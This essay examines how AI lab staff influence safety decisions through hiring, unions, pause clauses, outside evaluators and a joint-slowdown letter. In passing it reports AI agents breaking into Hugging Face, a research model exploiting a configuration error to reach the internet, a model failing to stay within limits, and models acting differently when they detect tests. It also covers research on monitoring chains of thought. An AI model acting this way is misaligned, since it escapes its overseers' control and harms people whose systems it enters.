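Many employees joined a lab because they thought it would do more good than its rivals. Campbell said OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and some people who left labs to start new ones say they wanted to build AI with different safety values. An employee who joined for this kind of reason may think the world is safer if her lab stays ahead. She can then worry a great deal about AI and still oppose a delay, because it would give the lead to a company she trusts less.

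Staff at every leading lab can make this argument, and its supporters can't easily fix that weakness. If employees at two labs each believe their own lab is the more careful one, both groups will work to stay ahead, and at least one of them is wrong. The belief is also convenient, since acting on it keeps employees in their jobs and raises the value of their shares. That doesn't make it false, and a lab that fell far behind would have little influence over how others build AI.

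Employees who hold this view may oppose a pause by their own lab but support one that also binds its rivals. Altman appealed to them at a staff meeting in September 2026, when he said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside other labs, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Irish Times. The article also reports that AI workers had been urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

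### Who joins and who leaves

The 2023 crisis is a poor guide to what OpenAI's current staff want, because most of them joined later. The company has grown from 770 employees to about 4,500, so at most 17% of today's staff could have signed the letter. In a company growing this fast, hiring affects the balance of opinion more than resignations do.

Brookings warns that some labs are tempted to hire only "true believers", who will criticise less. Labs may not need to do this deliberately, because applicants select themselves. People who think building frontier AI is reckless will seldom apply to do it, and some researchers left Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. Recruiters could also start to avoid candidates interested in safety if they come to associate such candidates with delays.

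Resignations push in the same direction, though more slowly, because they remove critics from the staff. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that AI systems were improving much faster while nobody yet knew how to control them safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

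But Coxon's departure also emboldened some of those who stayed. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", The Irish Times reported. Within days Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced similar fears under their own names. None of them resigned to do so. Pamela Mishkin, who had left OpenAI, took the opportunity to announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and encouraged people still in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there.

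### What staff as a whole think

No survey with a published response rate seems to have asked lab employees whether they want AI development to slow down. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees, which doesn't show how common their views were. Several hundred staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, but people who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or not seen it.

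A survey would help only if most people answered it. If a lab sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees and 200 replied, 140 of them in favour of a slowdown, a newspaper could report that 70% of respondents want to slow down. But the true share among all employees could be anywhere from 14% to 94%, depending on the views of the 800 who didn't reply. Worried employees might be more likely than others to reply, or less likely because they fear managers would trace their answers.

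Lab managers know more than their critics about who might leave, because they see exit interviews, rejected offers and internal discussions. Without good data, employees may overestimate their support and make a threat they can't carry out, or underestimate it and never organise.

### Requests at the offer stage

Some AI safety advocates suggest pressing a lab before joining it. A company that has just offered someone a job wants her to accept and may be competing with other employers, so it gives her opinions more weight than it did before the offer or will after she joins.

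A candidate can negotiate for safety policies much as she would negotiate her salary. On the call after the offer, she says she is keen on the job but one or two changes would make the decision easy. She might ask for a larger alignment team (researchers who work on making AI systems act as people intend), a policy protecting whistleblowers, or a published safety plan. If she turns the offer down, she tells the recruiter which missing policy was the reason. If she accepts, she can praise the lab's better safety practices in public, so that managers see what attracted her.

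Even turning down a job offer can have some effect, because the recruiter has to explain to a manager why the lab lost a candidate it wanted. One such explanation changes little, but if 15 of the 100 researchers a lab offers jobs to in a year name the same missing policy, the recruitment team can report the pattern and suggest adopting the policy.

There is little evidence that candidates can win safety concessions by asking for them before they accept an offer. An anonymous lab employee who recommends the method says they have seen candidates succeed and have heard recruiters say that such requests influence strategy, but gives no details that an outsider could check. Candidates also know little about what goes on inside the lab, so they may ask for something that sounds good but achieves little. A recruiter's promise may not bind the lab when it sets the safety team's budget the next year,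 and the candidate loses most of her bargaining power once she signs. She should therefore ask the lab to make the change before she starts, or to put the promise in her contract.

A more basic objection is that a lab is unlikely to concede much for one hire. It might well publish a whistleblower policy to recruit a good researcher, but it would hardly delay a model release to do so. Most candidates who insist on a larger concession will end up working elsewhere, and the lab will hire someone who asked for less.

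### A union for AI lab staff

A union could keep its bargaining power after its members sign their contracts. Supporters of the idea, recently including the blog Astral Codex Ten, argue that staff with rare skills could demand slower and more careful development and stop work if refused. A union with members at several labs could make the same demand of all of them, so no lab would fall behind the others by agreeing. Unions in other industries have long campaigned for safer workplaces and defended members who report hazards. OpenAI has no recognised union, and the union drive at Google DeepMind is unfinished.

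The main objection is that union members may not want to slow AI development. A union has to win a majority and then represents everyone in the group it bargains for, including people who are excited by the technology or waiting for the company to go public. If OpenAI had had a union in November 2023, it would probably have organised the campaign to bring Altman back. A union that favoured speed could do further harm by lobbying against regulation, because it would have credibility as the workers' representative.

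Supporters reply that a union can make a company more cautious even if the union is no more cautious than management. Managers who have to negotiate a change before making it can't act as quickly, and they have to hear from the people who know the systems best. Supporters also observe that unions have often slowed or stopped work and have rarely organised to speed it up. But unions usually stopped work to protect their own members or win better terms, and AI's most serious risks fall mainly on people outside the company.

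American labour law is a further obstacle. Employers have to bargain with unions over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over basic business decisions such as which products to sell, and a model's release date probably counts as one. A union might do more for safety by bargaining over dismissal. Many union contracts let a company dismiss someone only for good cause and let the employee challenge the decision before a neutral arbitrator. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could have used such a clause to make the company present its evidence.

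Brookings proposes works councils, elected staff bodies that advise executives in some European countries. A council could insist that a company consult affected groups before a launch. Brookings tries to reassure employees who fear that sharing power would slow their company down, arguing that it can make companies more competitive and even quicker. That may be true, but it would make a works council less useful to anyone who wants one in order to slow the company down.

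### Whether automation will weaken the staff

All these proposals depend on labs needing their employees, and AI may be reducing that need. If an AI system can do 40% of a junior researcher's job this year and more the next, managers will worry less about losing her. People who make this argument expect safety staff to have real bargaining power for only one or two more years.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

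The company measured both figures itself and used its own models to produce the ratings behind the second. It also sells coding tools and is preparing to list its shares, so it gains if investors believe the numbers. The share of merged code measures volume, so a line of a routine test counts as much as a line of a new training method. An engineer may also have decided what Claude should write, rejected its first two attempts and checked the third. "Led" includes work that Claude did under human supervision, although the word sounds closer to replacement.

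Other self-reports should also be read with caution. In a METR (2026) survey, people estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR also found tentative signs that the highest estimates were too high.

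Even accurate figures would not show that staff had already lost leverage, because partial automation can make a person harder to do without. Suppose a project used to take an engineer 100 hours and AI now does 80 of them. She can run five projects in the time one used to take, so her resignation would hold up all five. But the lab also needs fewer engineers for the same amount of research, and a colleague may have time to take over. Her leverage depends on whether the lab uses AI to do more research or to employ fewer people. If AI learns to do the last 20 hours as well, her resignation would no longer delay the projects.

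The people who decide what to research will probably keep their leverage longest, because a lab that replaces many of its programmers with software can still depend on the few people who know which experiments are worth running. When OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026, it said that people still set its research priorities. An experienced AI technologist told a Brookings writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown by the time he wrote about it, but standout researchers were still earning $5 million or more a year.

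Safety researchers are in a weaker position because the lab can release a product without some of their work. Part of their influence may come from colleagues who make the models more capable, are harder to replace, and would be unhappy at a lab that neglected safety. If so, safety researchers could lose influence when AI takes over those colleagues' jobs, even if it can't yet do safety research. One advantage they have is that someone must check the AI systems that increasingly do the research. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so a lab would be unwise to let them check one another unsupervised. But the people who do these checks gain leverage only if the lab has to wait for the results.

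Automation also removes people who might object. Google needed engineers for Project Maven, and some refused to work on it. If an AI model refused a task, the company could retrain it or go back to an earlier version, and the model could not leave for a competitor.

As fewer people are indispensable, each one's beliefs matter more. Jakub Pachocki was one of the three researchers who resigned in support of Altman on the first day of the 2023 crisis. By September 2026 he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Reporter.gr lists him among those who thought the leading labs should be ready to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to gain confidence in their safeguards.

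## Safety commitments that can delay one company's release

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Below-freezing weather was forecast, and the engineers feared that the rubber rings in each booster's joints would be too stiff to seal them. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, when hot gas had escaped past some of them.

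NASA officials on the conference call objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. They pointed out that gas had also escaped on a much warmer day. Thiokol's managers then asked for time to talk privately. A senior vice-president told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch while the engineers still opposed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

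The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at NASA's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that the officials who made the final decision had not heard about the engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, but this time the engineers were expected to prove it was unsafe. The engineers couldn't do so, partly because they had compared only the flights with damaged rings. The effect of cold was obvious when the commission added the flights with undamaged rings.

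Staff at an AI lab who want to delay a model often have to show a good reason to wait, because otherwise the company will release it on the date already set. Employees therefore ask for commitments that help them find such a reason before that date, or that require the company to show its safeguards work before release.

### Where staff can affect a release

Safety researchers need computing power to find out what a model will do. For example, they may train a copy of it to deceive people and check whether the company's monitoring catches the deception. These experiments use the same chips that other teams want for building the next model, so a safety team that gets too few of them may have little to report by the launch date.

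Testing time matters for a similar reason. Suppose testers have a 3% chance each day of discovering a particular dangerous ability. They then have a 19% chance of finding it within a week and an 84% chance within 60 days. A company that cuts its tests from 60 days to seven is much more likely to get a clean result, but that result is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

The findings go to a launch review, where executives or a committee decide what to do. Employees usually prepare the evidence but have no vote. At OpenAI, a committee of board members has had the authority to delay releases since September 2024. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

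A pause clause leaves reviewers less discretion. Outside access adds assessors whose promotions don't depend on the launch and who may be free to publish their findings.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Two researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over the four years. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, so the promise helped the company recruit.

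The wording left the schedule open. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the end. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under such a promise, a company that pledges a fifth of its 100,000 chips and then grows to a million has to provide only 20,000, or 2% of its new total.

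OpenAI does not seem to have managed even that. About half a dozen people told Fortune that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its share never came close to the promised amount. Leike resigned that May, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, though some members moved to teams where they could do similar work.

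Staff probably won this commitment. Sutskever had the technical standing to ask for a fifth of the chips, and he sat on the board that oversaw the company. But he lost his seat in November 2023, after voting to dismiss Sam Altman, and the team lost its most powerful ally four months into the four-year commitment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Goldman that about 30 people there had once worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described people "individually giving up" rather than protesting together, so managers never had to choose between giving the team the chips and losing about 14 people at once. A published monthly count of the team's computing time would have shown the shortfall early, while Sutskever still had influence and the others still worked there.

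### A week to test GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week before releasing the model that May. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to announce GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

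More time would probably not have stopped this launch. OpenAI's August safety report rated the model's persuasiveness a borderline medium risk, and the company's Preparedness Framework allowed the release of models rated medium. The employees objected to the process, since a more dangerous model might have passed just as easily in the same week.

The complaint apparently led to no lasting change. An OpenAI representative told the Post that the company was rethinking how it ran such tests, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

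OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated testing can run thousands of attempts overnight, so a day of testing in 2025 may well have achieved more than a day in 2023. But it mostly checks for dangers that someone has already thought of, and presumably no one had thought of the abilities that took two months to find. Employees would have had a stronger case if the framework had set a minimum period for people to examine a model freely.

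### The dispute over an adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults from December. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the plan and raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). OpenAI dismissed her in January on grounds she disputes.

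OpenAI had already missed its December date for the feature, and it postponed the launch again. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-estimation software had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and that the company's own well-being advisers opposed the launch. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

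The plan's opponents therefore got roughly what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much Beiermeister contributed. An age check that lets through about one child in eight is a reason to wait, regardless of who objects. OpenAI was also dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products, and losing erotic chat mattered much less than losing a new flagship model would have. Other employees may have learned more from her dismissal than from the company's eventual decision. OpenAI has not promised to withhold the feature permanently, so it could still revive it.

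### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model developed dangerous abilities before the required safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026 the company removed that commitment. Under the new policy, it would delay a model only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

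Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. In its published explanation, the company added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not achieve the strictest security on its own. It promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

Kaplan's point about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. The main difference by 2026 was that its models had come much closer to the levels at which the clause would have required expensive safeguards. No pause under the clause became public in nearly two and a half years. Anthropic adopted and kept the commitment while it required little of the company, so no one can say whether Anthropic would have carried it out.

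Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the new policy, publicly defended the change. He argued that a strict clause gives people at the company a reason to conclude that a model is less dangerous than it is, or that its safeguards are better than they are, because an honest assessment could halt the company's main work. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, which needed tighter security under the policy at the time, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, but it could also justify keeping the clause and having someone outside the company judge whether Anthropic had met it.

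Staff who were unhappy with Anthropic's direction mostly spoke about the race rather than the clause. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned two weeks before the change and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", Tech Brew reports. Jacob Coxon's public resignation that September was also about the race. Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's warning but was less critical of Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

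No staff petition to keep the clause seems to be public. Employees who want a careful company to stay ahead may have thought it was a mistake to make a promise that bound only Anthropic.

Putting a pause clause into law is also difficult. California's SB 53 holds labs to their published frameworks, but Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. An employee who reports that Anthropic has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not be reporting a breach of the law.

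Other labs have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers, grading nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger levels. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the assessment, campaigns for strong action on AI risk and chose reviewers who largely share its concerns, so the grades are open to dispute. The changes to the companies' published policies, however, are easy to check.

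### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times after an incident. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

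OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). It covered internal use of the company's frontier models as well as training. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted test environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also cut off internet access before resuming.

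The incidents explain these pauses much better than staff pressure does. Two employees' warnings about monitoring reportedly changed nothing before the Hugging Face breach, but afterwards the company was willing to stop training. An incident makes refusing harder almost immediately, because customers, regulators and victims all want to know what the company is doing about it.

Staff could still have influenced how long the pauses lasted and what OpenAI repaired. Two weeks before the September incident, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. Employees who wanted a pause therefore had a senior ally, though no public account describes who proposed stopping or whether anyone opposed it.

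A week after the September incident, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to "safety concerns voiced by its researchers". This is the most direct suggestion that staff caused one of the year's delays, but it is one line in a local broadcaster's timeline, with no details about who raised the concerns or how managers responded.

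The two explanations may also describe the same events. Researchers run the internal tests, so it is their job to tell executives when a model fails. This becomes pressure only if they have to argue with managers who would prefer to release the model anyway. Minutes of the launch review would show whether they did, but OpenAI has not published any.

Shelving GPT-6.1 put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since customers had to wait for an improved model while competitors released theirs. But OpenAI had introduced GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the decision delayed the product line by weeks. The company made no public promise about what it would do if a later model failed the same tests.

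### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed its next model although no incident had prompted the delay. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

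Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic would use the delay to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of some new models, and that Amodei wrote that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

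Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, days after a coalition declared that the company was not a safe lab. Neither event can explain the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' public warnings came about seven weeks earlier and may have made a delay easier to propose. But no one has published evidence that staff asked for this delay, and Amodei does not say that they did. The security work is another plausible reason, since an unfinished computing system built to protect the weights would hold up training even without pressure from employees.

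Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic did what it announced. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger still believes the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems sensible. An employee who knew the original schedule could tell whether the six-week delay was real, but might need to break a confidentiality agreement to say so.

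Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would erase about half of it. Anthropic's existing business continued because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Most of the harm to its business will come later, when customers wait longer for the next generation.

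Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence about what a delay costs. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks, and an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy them. Employees can still mention the rise to a manager who insists that any such announcement would ruin the share price.

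Earlier in the year Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said in October that the company had probably lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result. If his account is right, Anthropic held back a finished model for longer after dropping its pause clause than it is known to have done in all the years it had the clause. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be careful without a rigid rule. But without such a rule, staff have little to appeal to if the leaders change their minds.

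Under a new Anthropic rule for future models, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Some projects could count as either kind of research, such as a method that makes a model both more obedient and more useful, and the company decides how to classify them. Researchers on these projects will often be the first to notice if the company starts exempting more work.

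### How much access the evaluators got

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman made the same promise that day. Keeping it meant letting outsiders see what their companies most wanted to protect. In the following weeks, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

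Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and it announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement with METR and Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo Research. The terms of the agreements differ a good deal.

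| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each group, accompanied on site | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
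| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the groups could not disclose the redactions themselves | No veto for Anthropic; METR may publicly challenge its narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. It lets METR publish findings about the company's practices, which could include a skipped test or a broken rule. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to survey misaligned behaviour more widely at OpenAI, but its first assessment there concerns a single large training run.

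Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a failed test. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects the company against false rumours, but an employee with no documents may not be able to get a warning into the report.

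Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. Its work with other evaluators is at an early stage. They have less access, and some need approval to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, the one on chemical and biological weapons. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz concludes that neither lab has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

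Staff had some influence on these arrangements, at least at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had argued internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The Hindustan Times reports that Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. Korbak may have won METR more access than it would otherwise have got, but the newspaper's account doesn't identify any particular access he secured.

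OpenAI's summer pilot began on the day it disclosed its part in the breach. The company and the evaluators had probably agreed to it earlier, so some people at OpenAI must have supported closer outside scrutiny before the public demanded it. The September promises are easier to link to outside events. METR published its report on the breach in late August, and Coxon resigned four days before Amodei made his commitment. Amodei said the speed of recent AI progress was one reason he acted.

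Competition for researchers may explain why Altman matched the promise so quickly. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits name a practice, he says, the other companies become much more interested in it. His account supports the advice that candidates should tell a lab why they turned it down. However, he is praising his own strategy, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

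### A proposal to keep models' reasoning readable

Staff involvement is easier to trace in a proposal about how labs design their models. Current reasoning models write out many of their steps before answering, so researchers may notice if a model is planning something harmful. Some newer designs could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. That might make the model more capable, but researchers would lose one of their best ways of monitoring it.

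Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, promoted the idea much as earlier employee networks had promoted partner benefits. In the summer of 2026 he posted a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, in an internal channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August he and several colleagues had written their own version, which asked companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. The Hindustan Times article adds that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

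OpenAI dismissed him before the proposal led to any binding rule. A few days later, in the statement printed by ETV Bharat, the company said that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". OpenAI thus accepted the researchers' argument without restricting its own next model. It could keep working on a less readable design until its competitors agreed to stop.

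## Asking all the labs to slow down together

An employee who asks her own lab to delay a model usually hears that a competitor will release one anyway. Jared Kaplan gave much the same answer in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause clause. A joint limit would answer this objection, because a lab that slows down alongside its competitors loses few customers to them. It also appeals to employees who trust their own lab more than the others and would hate for it to fall behind. By the summer of 2026, staff at several labs wanted a way to slow all the labs at once.

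A demand that all the labs slow down together is harder to grant than a demand on one company, because no chief executive can deliver a joint limit alone. Employees have to get several companies to act at once, or get a government to act, and a government has little reason to fear that they will quit.

### When a company would keep its promise

Game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what other people will do, helps explain when a joint limit could hold. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. The table gives A's payoff in points that combine profit with the risk of disaster, and B's payoffs mirror A's. The numbers are invented. The two columns differ only in what A gets by racing while B slows down.

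| What the companies do | A's points in a prisoner's dilemma | A's points in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 6 | 3 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two labs, A and B, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 6 points instead of 4 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 4 points each they'd get by slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' actual situation this way.

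The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In this game, A prefers to slow down if B does. Companies might see things this way if they thought racing alone carried a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin the racer too. But A still races if it expects B to, so mistrust can keep both racing even though they would rather slow down together. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

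Suppose A announces that it will slow down if B does. In the stag hunt B can believe this, because A would lose a point by breaking its word. In the prisoner's dilemma A would gain 2 points by waiting for B to slow down and then racing, so the announcement alone gives B very little reason to trust A.

Outside inspectors help in both games. In the stag hunt, they only have to reassure each company that the other has slowed down, but in the prisoner's dilemma, the companies also need a penalty for cheating. If inspectors catch cheating half the time, the penalty has to be more than 4 points to outweigh the gain of 2. B could punish A by starting to race again, but that might come too late if A has already gained a lasting lead.

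It can also matter whether each company knows what the other's staff think. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will slow down. In the stag hunt, A then expects 1.8 points from racing and 1.6 from slowing down, so it races. If a public letter shows that B's researchers want to slow down too, and A raises its estimate to 60%, slowing down becomes the better choice, with 2.4 expected points against 2.2 for racing. A public letter would do more than a private poll at each company, because B also has to know what A's staff think and that A has seen the letter.

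Staff opinion changes the prisoner's dilemma only if staff would act on it. If a company that broke a joint limit would lose enough people to lower its payoff by 3 points, racing alone would be worth 3 points instead of 6, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

Conditional promises to slow down are fragile because there are more than two labs. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. In June 2026 Anthropic made a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a pledge that "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

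Outsiders also can't easily tell which game the labs are playing. Mowshowitz wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, since a yes would suggest a stag hunt. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that reason would not apply if those states paused too.

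### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. The signatories thought that the world might need "the option to buy time" and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some news reports described the letter as a call to slow AI down.

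The letter did not list the tools. They would presumably include ways to check how much computing power a lab uses for training, and an agreed way to decide when a limit applies.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the letter's drafting. The letter separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be, so people who disagreed on these points could still sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

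About 86% of the people who had signed by early August did so by the end of the first day, so the organisers must have collected most of the names privately beforehand. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first day's total in its headline. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290 soon afterwards, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had 1,324 by early August.

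*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), is a copy of the public list made that day. It has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of these signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The few others came from companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Jacob Coxon, Jasmine Wang and Sofia Liguori were on the list, and all three had left their companies by the end of October.

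Mowshowitz also reprinted an attempt by Andrew Trask to work out what share of each lab's staff had signed.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees according to LinkedIn | Signatures, evening of 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

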